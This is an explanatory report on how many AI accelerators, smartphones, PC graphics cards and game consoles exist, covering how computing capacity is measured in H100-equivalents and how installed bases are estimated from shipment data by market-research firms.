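# How many GPUs, AI chips and smartphones exist, and how fast AI computing capacity is growing

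## What is being counted, and how is computing power measured?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers built the first ones to draw images on a screen, which requires repeating the same short calculation for millions of pixels. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, mostly multiply very large tables of numbers, which also involves many simple calculations that can be done at once. Chips descended from graphics hardware therefore came to do most AI work, both training (building a model) and inference (running the finished model). Epoch AI, a research organisation that produces most of the public estimates of AI hardware, regards the total quantity of AI chips and its growth rate as a key factor in how much research, training and deployment the field can do.

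### Three populations called "GPU"

The word "GPU" covers three groups of chips that differ enormously in number and in power.

Nearly every phone and PC processor contains a GPU, a block of circuits that sits on the same piece of silicon as the main processor and draws the display. The world has billions of GPUs if these are included, because billions of people own phones.

Gamers and video editors want more performance than that block can deliver, so they buy separate graphics cards or game consoles. These number in the hundreds of millions. A console's GPU usually shares a chip with the main processor too, but it is far larger than a phone's. A PC with a graphics card often has two GPUs, one on the card and one inside the processor, so GPU and PC counts will not match.

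Data-centre AI accelerators, or AI chips, are the smallest group. NVIDIA, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs, while Google calls its own TPUs and Amazon calls its own Trainium. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (2025), by Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI, excludes chips for self-driving cars and NVIDIA's gaming GPUs from its count, though some AI developers use gaming GPUs. It also rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre GPU, down to zero for lack of information.

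A unit count treats every chip as equal, whether it is in a phone or a server. Computing capacity weights each chip by how much arithmetic it can do, so a small group of powerful chips can have more capacity than a large group of weak ones.

### Installed base and shipments

Shipments are the devices that makers sell or deliver in a period, usually a quarter or a year. The installed base, or stock, is the number of devices in use on a given date. One simple rule connects them:

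stock this year = stock last year + shipments − retirements

An invented example shows how differently the rule works in a booming market and a flat one. Every device lasts four years, so one shipped in year 1 goes out of use in year 5. Shipments triple every year in the booming market and stay constant in the flat one. All figures are in thousands.

| Year | Booming: shipments | Booming: retirements | Booming: stock | Flat: shipments | Flat: retirements | Flat: stock |
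|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| 4 | 27 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 120 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 | 120 | 30 | 30 | 120 |

Both markets end year 5 with 120,000 devices in use, but the devices in the booming market are much newer. In that market, 81,000 devices (68%) shipped in the latest year, and 90% shipped in the latest two. In the flat market, 25% shipped in the latest year.

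The lifetime assumption also matters much more when sales are flat than when they are booming. If the devices last five years, the stock in year 5 is 121,000 with booming sales and 150,000 with flat sales, so the estimate of 120,000 is nearly right in the first case and 20% too low in the second. Once sales have levelled off, the stock equals yearly shipments times lifetime, so an error in the lifetime causes a proportional error in the estimated stock.

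NVIDIA's AI chips typically last an estimated three to six years (You, Somala and Edelman), but Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that growth makes them a small correction. Its growth figures support this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. Ignoring retirements, these figures imply that two thirds of the capacity at the end of 2025 had been installed that year, and about nine tenths in 2024 or 2025.

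A total of this kind adds up deliveries, so it differs slightly from the installed base. It includes some chips that their owners have permanently switched off. It also includes some that are not yet running, because Epoch AI tries to count a chip once it is ready for installation, and some chips then wait for a data centre to be finished.

### Speed and number formats

Chip makers rate speed in operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers can include a fraction. For whole numbers, makers use OP/s, or TOPS for trillions of operations per second. A chip's peak throughput is its highest theoretical rate, and the figure means little unless the number format is also known.

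A number format fixes how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. A 32-bit format can distinguish about 4.3 billion values, a 16-bit format 65,536, an 8-bit format 256, and a 4-bit format only 16. Using fewer bits means rounding numbers more coarsely, but neural networks still work surprisingly well. Epoch AI reports that AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4, that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and that little room remains to go lower.

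NVIDIA's specifications show the pattern for the A100, its leading AI chip before late 2022, and for its successor, the H100. The rates are in trillions of operations per second.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit rate | 19.5 | 67 |
| 16-bit rate | 312 | about 990 |
| 8-bit rate | 624 | 1,979 |
| 4-bit rate | 1,248 | none listed |
| Memory | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 or 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
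| Power rating | 400 W | up to 700 W |

From 16 bits down, each halving of the number of bits doubles the rate. The jump from 32 to 16 bits is much larger because the 32-bit figure is for the chip's general-purpose circuits, while the lower formats run on Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply tables of numbers.

NVIDIA lists a different 8-bit rate for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. That rate relies on sparsity, a technique NVIDIA introduced with the A100. If enough of the numbers in a network are zero, and in the right pattern, the chip can skip them and double its throughput. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, lists both H100 rates, 1,979 for ordinary "dense" work and 3,958 with sparsity. Comparing one chip's dense rate with another's sparse rate introduces an error of a factor of two.

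### Memory, bandwidth and power

Memory size determines which models fit on a chip. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 280 GB at 32 bits per parameter, 140 GB at 16, 70 GB at 8 and 35 GB at 4. An H100 with 80 GB can hold the 8-bit version, with little space left. When a model is too big, engineers split it across several chips, which must then exchange data constantly.

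Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can read that data. It matters most when a language model writes its answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory and do a little arithmetic on them, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an explainer by the investor Wing VC.

To generate one token with the 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read the 70 GB of parameters from memory at 3.35 TB/s. The calculations, at roughly two operations per parameter, take about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate. With a single user, the calculating circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time, and the chip could generate at most about 48 tokens per second, however fast those circuits were. Operators reduce this idle time by batching, which means serving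 many users at once so that each reading of the parameters is used for all of them. Training is much less affected because it uses very large batches.

More memory bandwidth directly increases speed. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with the same calculating circuits and better memory, and SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists its bandwidth as 4.8 TB/s. The same calculation gives about 69 tokens per second for the H200.

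A chip's power rating, or thermal design power, is roughly the most electricity it can draw continuously. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre draws about twice the combined rating of its chips, once servers, networking and cooling are included. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, which have a combined rating of 70 megawatts, would therefore need about 140 megawatts.

### The H100-equivalent

To add up chips of many designs one needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), and Epoch AI defines it by peak dense 8-bit throughput:

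H100e per chip = the chip's peak 8-bit rate ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit rate (about 1,979 trillion operations per second)

Multiplying a chip's H100e value by the number of chips gives the capacity of a fleet. An A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second, about 0.32 times the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it takes a little over three A100s to make one H100e. TPUv7, a Google chip that entered production in the second half of 2025, performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them amount to 2.3 million H100e.

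Epoch AI chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8 bits because the major laboratories now train and run models in 8-bit formats. Its researchers say that another format would usually give similar ratios between chips, since peak rates tend to fall in proportion as the number of bits rises. For other purposes Epoch AI uses Total Processing Performance, the peak rate multiplied by the number of bits. This is 4,992 for the A100 and 15,832 for the H100, again a ratio of 0.32 (own arithmetic).

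The choice of precision does matter for chips with fast 4-bit circuits. Epoch AI counts a B200, from the NVIDIA generation after the H100, as about 2.5 H100e. SemiAnalysis lists the B200's 4-bit rate as 9,000 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA lists no 4-bit rate for the H100, but if the H100 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, the B200 is about 4.5 times as fast on 4-bit work.

Peak figures are misleading because they are calculated as if a chip runs at its top clock speed with every calculating circuit busy, but in real workloads chips often wait for memory or for other chips. For example, an H200 counts as exactly one H100e even though it has 43% higher bandwidth. Epoch AI's newer Inference Performance Index, described in its *AI chips*, accounts for this kind of difference.

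Even so, measuring in H100e is far more informative than counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023, Google took delivery of about 388,000 TPU v5e chips and NVIDIA sold about 422,000 H100s and H200s. But the v5e is a small, cheap chip for inference, so those TPUs came to only 77,000 H100e, less than a fifth of the capacity NVIDIA sold. In the same dataset, NVIDIA's chips range from about 0.15 H100e for the H20, which NVIDIA weakened to comply with US export rules on sales to China, to about 2.5 for the B200.

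Chip counts and computing capacity grow at different rates for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. It estimates that their combined capacity doubled to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are more powerful.

### Doubling times

Writers on AI hardware often express growth as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at its current rate. Suppose a quantity grows by a factor g each year. After t months it has grown by g^(t/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives:

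doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32. A quantity that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles every 8.32 ÷ 0.916 ≈ 9.1 months, and one that grows 3.3-fold a year doubles every 7.0 months. These results match the rounded doubling times of nine and seven months that Epoch AI publishes for those growth factors. If the number of devices of one type grows by 2% a year, it takes 35 years to double.

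A doubling time can refer to the stock of chips or to the flow of new ones, and the two can differ. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the stock tripled and newly installed capacity rose 2.7-fold, which imply doubling times of 7.6 and 8.4 months (own arithmetic). The two rates converge only if shipments grow steadily for several years. If shipments stopped growing, the flow would have no doubling time, while the stock would keep rising as long as new chips outnumbered retired ones.

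## How many smartphones are in use?

People were using roughly 5 billion smartphones at the end of 2025, and the number was growing by about 2% a year. Market-research firms estimate this number from sales and how long phones last, since nobody counts the phones directly. The mobile industry's trade body and a United Nations agency instead estimate how many people own or use a phone.

### Two firms, two totals

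In *Narrative*, a summary of its forecast for 88 countries, the market-research firm TechInsights predicted that the number of smartphones in use would grow by 2% in 2025 to 4.7 billion. TechInsights also forecasts yearly phone sales, so it probably derives the number in use from sales, removing phones as they reach an assumed age.

Counterpoint Research, a rival firm, published its results on 10 February 2026. Pathak and Chauhan (2026), in *Active Installed Base*, reported that eight brands each had more than 200 million phones in use and that nearly one phone in four was an iPhone. Counterpoint also found that the number of phones in use grew 2% in 2025, but press accounts of its research give each brand's share but not the total number of phones. Shaik (2026), in *There are over a billion active Samsung smartphones worldwide*, lists shares of about 24% for Apple, 19% for Samsung and 12%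 for Xiaomi. Only Apple and Samsung have more than a billion active phones each, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Installed Base Grows 2% in 2025*.

The total follows from Samsung's figures. If 19% of the base is more than 1 billion phones, then:

installed base > 1 billion ÷ 0.19 ≈ 5.26 billion

The 19% is rounded, and a true share just under 19.5% would lower the result to about 5.13 billion (own arithmetic). Counterpoint's base must therefore be at least 0.4 billion phones, or 9%, larger than TechInsights'. Figures for the smaller brands do little to narrow down how much larger it is. Realme has about 3% of the base and fewer than 200 million phones, which only rules out a total above 8 billion.

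The two firms disagree mainly about iPhones. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Installed Base Forecast by Operating Systems for 88 Countries* puts Apple's share of the installed base at 17%, compared with Counterpoint's 24%. We calculated the figures in the table, in billions of phones, by multiplying each firm's percentages by its total, using 5.26 billion as Counterpoint's total.

| | TechInsights | Counterpoint |
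|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| All other phones | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Total | 4.70 | 5.26 |

The counts differ by almost half a billion for iPhones but only 0.1 billion for other phones. If Samsung has well over a billion phones in use, all of Counterpoint's numbers rise in proportion, and the counts of other phones also differ more.

Second-hand phones could explain this pattern. According to TelecomLead, Counterpoint attributes the size of Apple's and Samsung's installed bases partly to long software support, strong resale values and phones that pass through several owners. If TechInsights assumes that phones of every brand last about equally long, it will miss more second-hand iPhones than other second-hand phones.

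The firms may also define "in use" differently. One might count an old phone that a child uses for games over Wi-Fi, or a spare that its owner switches on twice a year, and another might not. Neither TechInsights' free summaries nor the press accounts of Counterpoint's research define the term.

TechInsights expects Huawei's HarmonyOS to overtake Apple's iOS as the second-largest smartphone operating system from 2026, but this forecast probably refers only to mainland China, the only place HarmonyOS is found. Worldwide, Android runs on 81% of smartphones in use and iOS on 17%, which leaves at most 2%, or under 100 million phones, for all other systems. HarmonyOS would need to gain about 700 million phones in a year to pass iOS worldwide.

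### Checking the totals against sales

When sales are steady, the number of phones in use equals yearly sales times the average lifetime of a phone. Sales rose by just 0.7% in 2025, to 1.17 billion, according to TechInsights' *Global Handset Smartphone Feature Phone Sales Forecast for 88 Countries* (2026). Counterpoint estimates that people now keep a new phone for nearly four years, according to 9to5Mac's *iPhone now accounts for nearly one in four active smartphones worldwide*. Multiplying the two gives about 4.7 billion phones, the same as TechInsights' total.

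That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the replacement cycle measures only how long the buyer of a new phone keeps it, and many phones then go to someone else. If, hypothetically, one phone in four got a second owner who used it for two years, the average lifetime would rise from 4 years to 4.5, and the installed base from 4.7 billion to about 5.3 billion. Even a modest second-hand market like this would be enough to close the gap between the two firms' estimates. Counterpoint attributes the growth of the installed base in 2025 to longer replacement cycles and a growing share of "second-life" phones.

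Sales figures also differ between firms. Omdia, another market-research firm, estimates that makers shipped 1.25 billion smartphones in 2025, according to ICT Business' *Global Smartphone Market Grew 2 Percent in 2025*. Four years of shipments at that rate come to 5.0 billion phones, not counting second-hand use. The check supports a total of around 5 billion but does not show which firm is closer.

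The stock rule also gives the number of phones that go out of use. A 2% rise to 4.7 billion adds about 90 million phones. Since people bought 1.17 billion, about 1.08 billion must have gone out of use during the year (own arithmetic), so more than nine in ten new phones replaced old ones.

TechInsights has cut its forecast for 2026 sales to 1.10 billion phones because AI companies' demand for memory chips is making phones more expensive. If 1.08 billion phones went out of use again, the number in use would grow by only 20 million, or 0.4%. But people who put off buying a phone keep their old one longer, so fewer should go out of use. The total at the end of 2026 will probably be within a few per cent of the total a year earlier.

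### Phones, people and connections

Some published figures are much larger or smaller, mostly because they count something other than phones. The main sources are the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026) covers mobile connections and the people who hold them. The GSMA also has a yearly series on people who go online with their own phone. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) explains this series, which combines data from operators, regulators and national statistics offices with surveys in poorer countries. In 2024, interviewers visited homes in 15 of these countries and questioned about 2,000 adults in India and about 1,000 in most of the others. Results from the series' 2026 edition are taken from GSMA Intelligence, the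 association's research arm, and *Mobile internet*, by the Greek news site Newsbeast. The ITU's estimates are taken from a press release, ITU (2026), and IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile connections | 8.8 billion | early 2026 | GSMA |
| People with a mobile subscription | 5.8 billion | early 2026 | GSMA |
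| People who go online with their own mobile device | 4.8 billion | end of 2025 | GSMA Intelligence |
| People who go online with their own smartphone | 4.6 billion | end of 2025 | Newsbeast |
| People who use the internet on any device | 6.3 billion | 2026 | ITU |
| People aged 10 or over who own a mobile phone of any kind | 84% | 2026 | IT-Online |

A connection is a line on a mobile network, usually one SIM card. Many people have more than one, for example for a work phone and a private phone, according to Digital Trends' *5 billion mobile users* (2017). Others put two SIM cards in one phone. Each subscriber has 1.5 connections on average (own arithmetic), so the number of connections is much higher than the number of devices.

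The 1.2 billion subscribers who are not online smartphone users either have feature phones, which are made mainly for calls and text messages, or have smartphones but never go online with them. The ITU's ownership figure of 84% also includes feature phones. If about 7 billion people are aged 10 or over, 84% of them is about 5.9 billion, close to the GSMA's count of subscribers.

Internet users outnumber smartphone users because people also go online with computers and with other people's phones. ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025) gives the example of children who use a parent's phone. The GSMA estimates that 650 million people go online only with a borrowed or shared mobile device.

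The GSMA's estimate of 4.6 billion smartphone users is another check on the two firms' totals. TechInsights' 4.7 billion leaves only 100 million phones for second handsets, work phones and smartphones whose owners never go online, which seems too few. Counterpoint's total leaves at least 500 million, which is more plausible. The evidence therefore leans towards more than 5 billion phones in use, but not conclusively, because the GSMA's estimates are themselves uncertain by a hundred million or more. GSMA (2023) announced in October 2023 that 4.3 billion people owned a smartphone, but its 2025 report implies 4.15 billion at the end of that year. The GSMA revises its past estimates when new data arrive, and owning a smartphone is not quite the same as going online with one.

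Sources often mistakenly report connections as smartphones and subscribers as smartphone users. The website TestMySpeed lists 7.4 billion smartphones in active use and 5.78 billion smartphone users (70.1% of the world's population), crediting both numbers to the data publisher DataReportal. But 5.78 billion is almost exactly the GSMA's count of people with any mobile subscription, and 7.4 billion is probably a count of smartphone connections. At 2025's rate of sales, the average phone would have to last more than six years for 7.4 billion to be in use (own arithmetic).

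### A saturated market

The number of smartphones in use grew from a tiny base in 2007, when the first iPhone came out and TechInsights' data begins, to around 5 billion in 2025. The rapid growth is mostly over. GSMA's yearly figures, which start in 2015, count people who go online with their own mobile device, nearly all of whom use a smartphone. We calculated the growth rates.

| Period | Users at start | Users at end | Growth per year |
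|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | 2.45 billion | 3.55 billion | 13% |
| 2018–2021 | 3.55 billion | 4.23 billion | 6% |
| 2021–2024 | 4.23 billion | 4.72 billion | 4% |

About 160 million people joined them in 2025, an increase of a little over 3%, compared with 190 million people in 2024. The total number of mobile subscribers has been growing slowly for longer. GSMA Intelligence's *Number of unique mobile subscribers worldwide hits five billion* (2017) reports that the total reached five billion in June 2017. It has since risen to 5.8 billion, which is growth of less than 2% a year.

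Few people remain who could easily become new users. About 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet, but only 270 million live outside the range of a mobile broadband network, Newsbeast reports from the GSMA's 2026 edition. Of the 3.1 billion within range, 70% have no device of their own. Among adults the share is about a third, so many of the people without a device must be children. For adults without one, the main barrier is price. At the end of 2025, the cheapest handsets that can go online cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, according to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability*.

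### Phones that can run generative models

Every smartphone can use a chatbot over the internet, but far fewer can use their own processor to run a model that generates text or images. Nobody has published a reliable count of these phones, partly because the count depends on which model the phone must run and how fast.

To run an AI model, a phone needs enough memory to hold it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.5 GB and one with 7 billion needs 3.5 GB (own arithmetic). The operating system and apps share that memory, so a cheap phone may not have room for either model. How fast the model runs depends on memory bandwidth and on the neural processing unit (NPU), the part of the chip that runs AI models. The GSMA notes that phone makers now include AI features in most premium phones and increasingly in mid-priced ones.

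The best available figure is Counterpoint's projection that makers would have shipped more than 1 billion phones able to run generative models by the third quarter of 2026. The public source for it is VoxBooster's *smartphone market statistics 2026*, an anonymous collection of market figures that does not include the definition Counterpoint used. The projection also covers shipments rather than phones in use.

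The number of phones in use that can run a generative model should be close to the number sold. Makers have sold them in quantity for only about three years, less than one replacement cycle, so most should still be working. That suggests about 1 billion in use in late 2026, or one smartphone in five. About three in ten of the phones sold over those three years would then be able to run a generative model (own arithmetic), which is plausible for a feature of more expensive phones. The GSMA's count of 1.5 billion people using 5G smartphones at the end of 2024 is consistent with this, since nearly all phones with the newest chips have 5G.

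The figure could still be far off. A definition that required a fast NPU and plenty of memory would exclude many phones that can run a small model slowly, while a looser one would include hundreds of millions of older phones.

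## How many GPUs are in home computers and game consoles?

Nearly all of the world's roughly 1.5 billion PCs contain a GPU, but most of these are part of the main processor and mainly display the desktop. Around 300 million GPUs in PCs are discrete, meaning separate chips with their own memory. People also use about 300 million game consoles. Nobody counts these machines directly, so all the estimates below combine sales with an assumed lifetime (own arithmetic).

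| Group | In use | Plausible range | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 1.5 billion | 1.2–1.7 billion | late 2026 |
| Desktop graphics cards | 220 million | 160–290 million | end of 2026 |
| Discrete GPUs in notebooks | 80 million | 60–105 million | end of 2026 |
| Game consoles | 300 million | 265–335 million | end of 2025 |

The PC and graphics card figures include machines in offices, because the shipment data do not separate them from machines in homes.

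### PCs and their built-in GPUs

Most public figures on PC graphics come from Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm that publishes quarterly shipment estimates. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) estimates that 72.8 million GPUs and about 61.4 million PC processors shipped in the third quarter of 2026. That is 118 GPUs for every 100 processors, a ratio the firm calls the attach rate.

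The share of new PCs with a discrete GPU is higher than the 18% found by assuming that every processor has a built-in GPU. That assumption leaves only 11.4 million discrete GPUs, barely enough to cover that quarter's desktop graphics cards and almost none for gaming notebooks. The count is probably too low because some desktop processors have no built-in GPU, so the graphics card is the only GPU in the PC.

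Processor shipments also give an estimate of the number of PCs. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC GPU shipments decreased by -1.3% from last quarter* reports 66.8 million processors shipped in the last quarter of 2025, and *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* reports 57.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. With the next two quarters, the total for the year to September 2026 is about 249 million. At that rate, if a PC lasts five to seven years, 1.2 to 1.7 billion are in use. Microsoft said in 2025 that Windows ran on more than 1.4 billion active devices, which fits this range but leaves out Macs.

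Gartner (2026), another market-research firm, estimated that makers shipped 62.8 million finished PCs in the first quarter of 2026, 5 million more than the number of processors. Gartner attributes that quarter's growth to sellers stocking up before price rises rather than to demand from buyers. Makers shipped 51.4 million notebooks that quarter, according to TechInsights' *Commercial Refresh and Cost Pressures Shape Notebook PC Market in Q1 2026* (2026), so notebooks make up about four fifths of new PCs. Few of them have a discrete GPU.

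Jon Peddie Research also forecasts a much higher installed base of PC GPUs, 3 billion by 2029. At the current rate of about 290 million GPUs a year, each would have to stay in use for ten years on average to reach that total. In 2021, when shipments were higher, at 101 million a quarter, the firm forecast 3.25 billion by 2025, according to TechPowerUp's *Jon Peddie Research*. A total of about 1.8 billion is more likely, based on 1.5 billion PCs with an average of 1.2 GPUs each.

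### Desktop graphics cards

The discrete GPU in a desktop PC is on a graphics card, which the industry calls an add-in board. Peddie (2026) estimated that makers shipped 44.8 million cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026 (*Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*). Peddie's estimates for earlier in 2026 were 11.8 million in the first quarter (*Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*) and 12.5 million in the second (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about 47 million.

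The table extends this series back to 2020 with rounded totals of the firm's quarterly estimates. The third column gives the total number of cards shipped from each year to the end of 2026. This equals the number in use if every card lasts exactly as long as the fourth column shows.

| Year | Cards shipped (millions) | Total from that year to end of 2026 (millions) | Assumed life |
|---|---|---|---|
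| 2026 | 47 | 47 | 1 year |
| 2025 | 45 | 92 | 2 years |
| 2024 | 35 | 127 | 3 years |
| 2023 | 31 | 158 | 4 years |
| 2022 | 38 | 196 | 5 years |
| 2021 | 49 | 245 | 6 years |
| 2020 | 42 | 287 | 7 years |

Assuming cards last seven years instead of four raises the estimate from 158 million to 287 million, or 82%. Cards go out of use at different ages. If all of them last four years and a quarter of the original number drops out each year after that, the average life is five and a half years and the total is 222 million.

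Jon Peddie Research seems to assume a shorter life. It sells its estimate of cards currently in use in a $3,000 report, but its free summaries have often included a forecast for a later year. The summary for the second quarter of 2026 included a forecast of 193 million cards in use by 2030, with shipments falling 2.5% a year from 2025. Shipments would then total 208 million over the five years to 2030, so 193 million cards would be about 4.7 years' worth of shipments. The same calculation gives about four years for an earlier forecast of 119 million cards by 2028, which TechPowerUp reprinted from the firm's release for the third quarter of 2024.

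A four-year life looks too short for many gaming cards, even allowing for the years that shops keep selling them. The GTX 1650, which NVIDIA launched in 2019, is still among the ten most common GPUs on the games platform Steam.

Between those two releases, *Global add-in board market* (Peddie, 2025) forecast 152 million by 2029. The forecast rose by more than 60% in under two years, mainly because shipments in 2025 were much higher than the firm had expected.

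The shipment figures are also uncertain, though much less so than the lifetime. Peddie's *Q4’25 PC graphics AIB shipments decreased -4.4% from last quarter* gave 11.5 million cards for that quarter, which the firm later raised to 11.9 million, according to PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026). In November 2026 the firm published two different changes for the third quarter, a fall of 4% in its report on all GPUs and, a week later, 9.9% in its report on cards. The two differ by about 0.7 million cards when applied to the previous quarter's 12.5 million. PC Gamer also has doubts about the quality of the data, and notes that the firm counts cards shipped rather than sold. Over several years that difference mostly disappears, because shops eventually sell their stock.

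The notebook figure is the weakest of the PC estimates. Peddie (2025), in *Q3’25 PC GPU shipments increased by 2.5% from last quarter*, expected 25% of PCs to have a discrete GPU over the following five years. A quarter of 249 million PCs a year is 62 million, and subtracting 47 million desktop cards leaves about 15 million notebook GPUs. If they last five and a half years on average, about 80 million are in use. Two quarters later, Peddie's firm gave the share as 12%, or only 30 million discrete GPUs a year. The two shares can't measure the same thing, because the firm counts more than 30 million desktop cards alone.

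### Mining, AI servers and a shrinking market

Not all of these cards are in home computers. In 2021 many buyers ran their cards day and night to mine cryptocurrency. Ethereum, the main currency mined on graphics cards, ended mining in September 2022, and miners then sold many used cards to gamers. If miners had bought a quarter of the cards shipped in 2021 and worn out half of those, the stock would now be at most 6 million cards (3%) smaller.

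Some small companies and researchers put gaming cards in servers for AI work. Epoch AI leaves NVIDIA's gaming GPUs out of its count of AI chips, so these cards belong in this section's total even though they are not in homes. There is no public count of them. If they made up 5% of the cards shipped since 2023, there would be about 8 million. Jon Peddie Research counts GPUs made for data centres separately, at 3.75 million in the third quarter of 2026.

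AI companies' demand for memory chips has made graphics cards more expensive, as it has phones. According to Peddie (2026), in *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*, card shipments usually rise 13.6% in the third quarter but fell this year, largely because of the higher prices. Some gamers had also bought early to avoid the price rises. NVIDIA has little financial reason to put gamers first, since data centres now bring in about 93% of its revenue (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

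The firm now forecasts that makers will ship 33.6 million cards in 2028, a quarter fewer than in 2025. The number in use would hardly change at first, because the cards going out of use would be from the weak years 2022 and 2023, and even 33.6 million is more than makers shipped in 2023. If cards last five years and makers ship about 40 million in 2027, 201 million would be in use at the end of 2028, compared with 196 million at the end of 2026.

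### What the Steam survey measures

The Steam Hardware Survey is the best public evidence on which graphics cards people own. Each month Valve, which runs Steam, asks a sample of its users for permission to record their computers' hardware. It publishes the results only as percentages, as tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) explains.

The Steam survey's percentages alone cannot give the total number of graphics cards. Steam users who agree to take part are not a random sample of PC owners, and many office workers and designers with graphics cards never use Steam. Even a perfect sample would give only each card's share, which would have to be multiplied by a total from another source.

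The RTX 5070 was the most common GPU in the November 2026 Steam survey, narrowly ahead of the five-year-old RTX 3060, with which it had tied in October (Schroth 2026, *November Steam Survey*). The shares below are from The Geek's *GeForce RTX 5070 стала самой популярной видеокартой Steam*, a Russian report on the survey. Launch years and memory sizes are from NVIDIA's product lines.

| GPU | Launched | Memory | Share |
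|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 2025 | 12 GB | 3.91% |
| RTX 3060 | 2021 | 12 GB (some 8 GB) | 3.74% |
| RTX 4060 (notebook) | 2023 | 8 GB | 3.61% |
| RTX 4060 (desktop) | 2023 | 8 GB | 3.44% |
| RTX 3050 | 2022 | 8 GB (some 6 GB) | 3.26% |
| RTX 5060 | 2025 | 8 GB | 3.20% |
| GTX 1650 | 2019 | 4 GB | 2.41% |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | 16 GB | 1.84% |

The Chinese site ITHome gives lower shares for the same month in *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), such as 3.68% for the RTX 5070. Its figures are about 94% of The Geek's for almost every card, probably because they are shares of all the computers surveyed, while The Geek's are shares of only the 93.57% that run Windows.

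Monthly changes in the Steam Hardware Survey are often too large to be real. In February 2026, the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 30.7 percentage points to 54%, according to TechSpot. In the same month, the RTX 5070's share rose from 2.87% to 9.42% (Khan, 2026, *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%*). These jumps happened because the sample included many more Chinese users, not because they bought millions of new cards that month. By November, Simplified Chinese was back at 21.9%.

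### How many cards can run a language model

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. To run one well, a graphics card first needs enough memory to hold it, because any part that doesn't fit has to sit in the PC's much slower main memory. An 8 GB card can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters if each parameter takes 4 bits and a quarter of the card's memory is set aside for the display and the text of the conversation.

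The table gives the same calculation for larger cards, with their shares in the Steam survey. The November 2025 shares are from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*, and the November 2026 shares are from ITHome. The October 2026 shares are the November 2026 shares minus the monthly changes.

| Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Nov 2025 | Oct 2026 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
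| 8 GB | 12 billion parameters | 33.4% | 26.9% | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 18 billion | 19.2% | 12.9% | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 24 billion | 8.1% | 26.4% | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 36 billion | – | 5.4% | 2.3% |

ITHome attributes the shift in Steam users' graphics cards between October and November to the spread of new mid-priced cards, while DonanımHaber's Turkish report *En popüler ekran kartları belli oldu* attributes it to falling interest in 16 GB cards. Neither explanation works, because either would require about one Steam user in eleven to have given up a 16 GB card within a month.

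Measurement error is a better explanation. Valve admitted in February 2026 that the survey had misreported the memory of some cards, and it changed the software to record whichever GPU in a computer has the most memory, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam Hardware Survey findings*. A built-in GPU borrows the PC's main memory, so it can appear to have 16 GB or more. HotHardware suspected this in August, when 16 GB had a 25.9% share in the survey even though the most common card sold with that much memory ranked only eighth.

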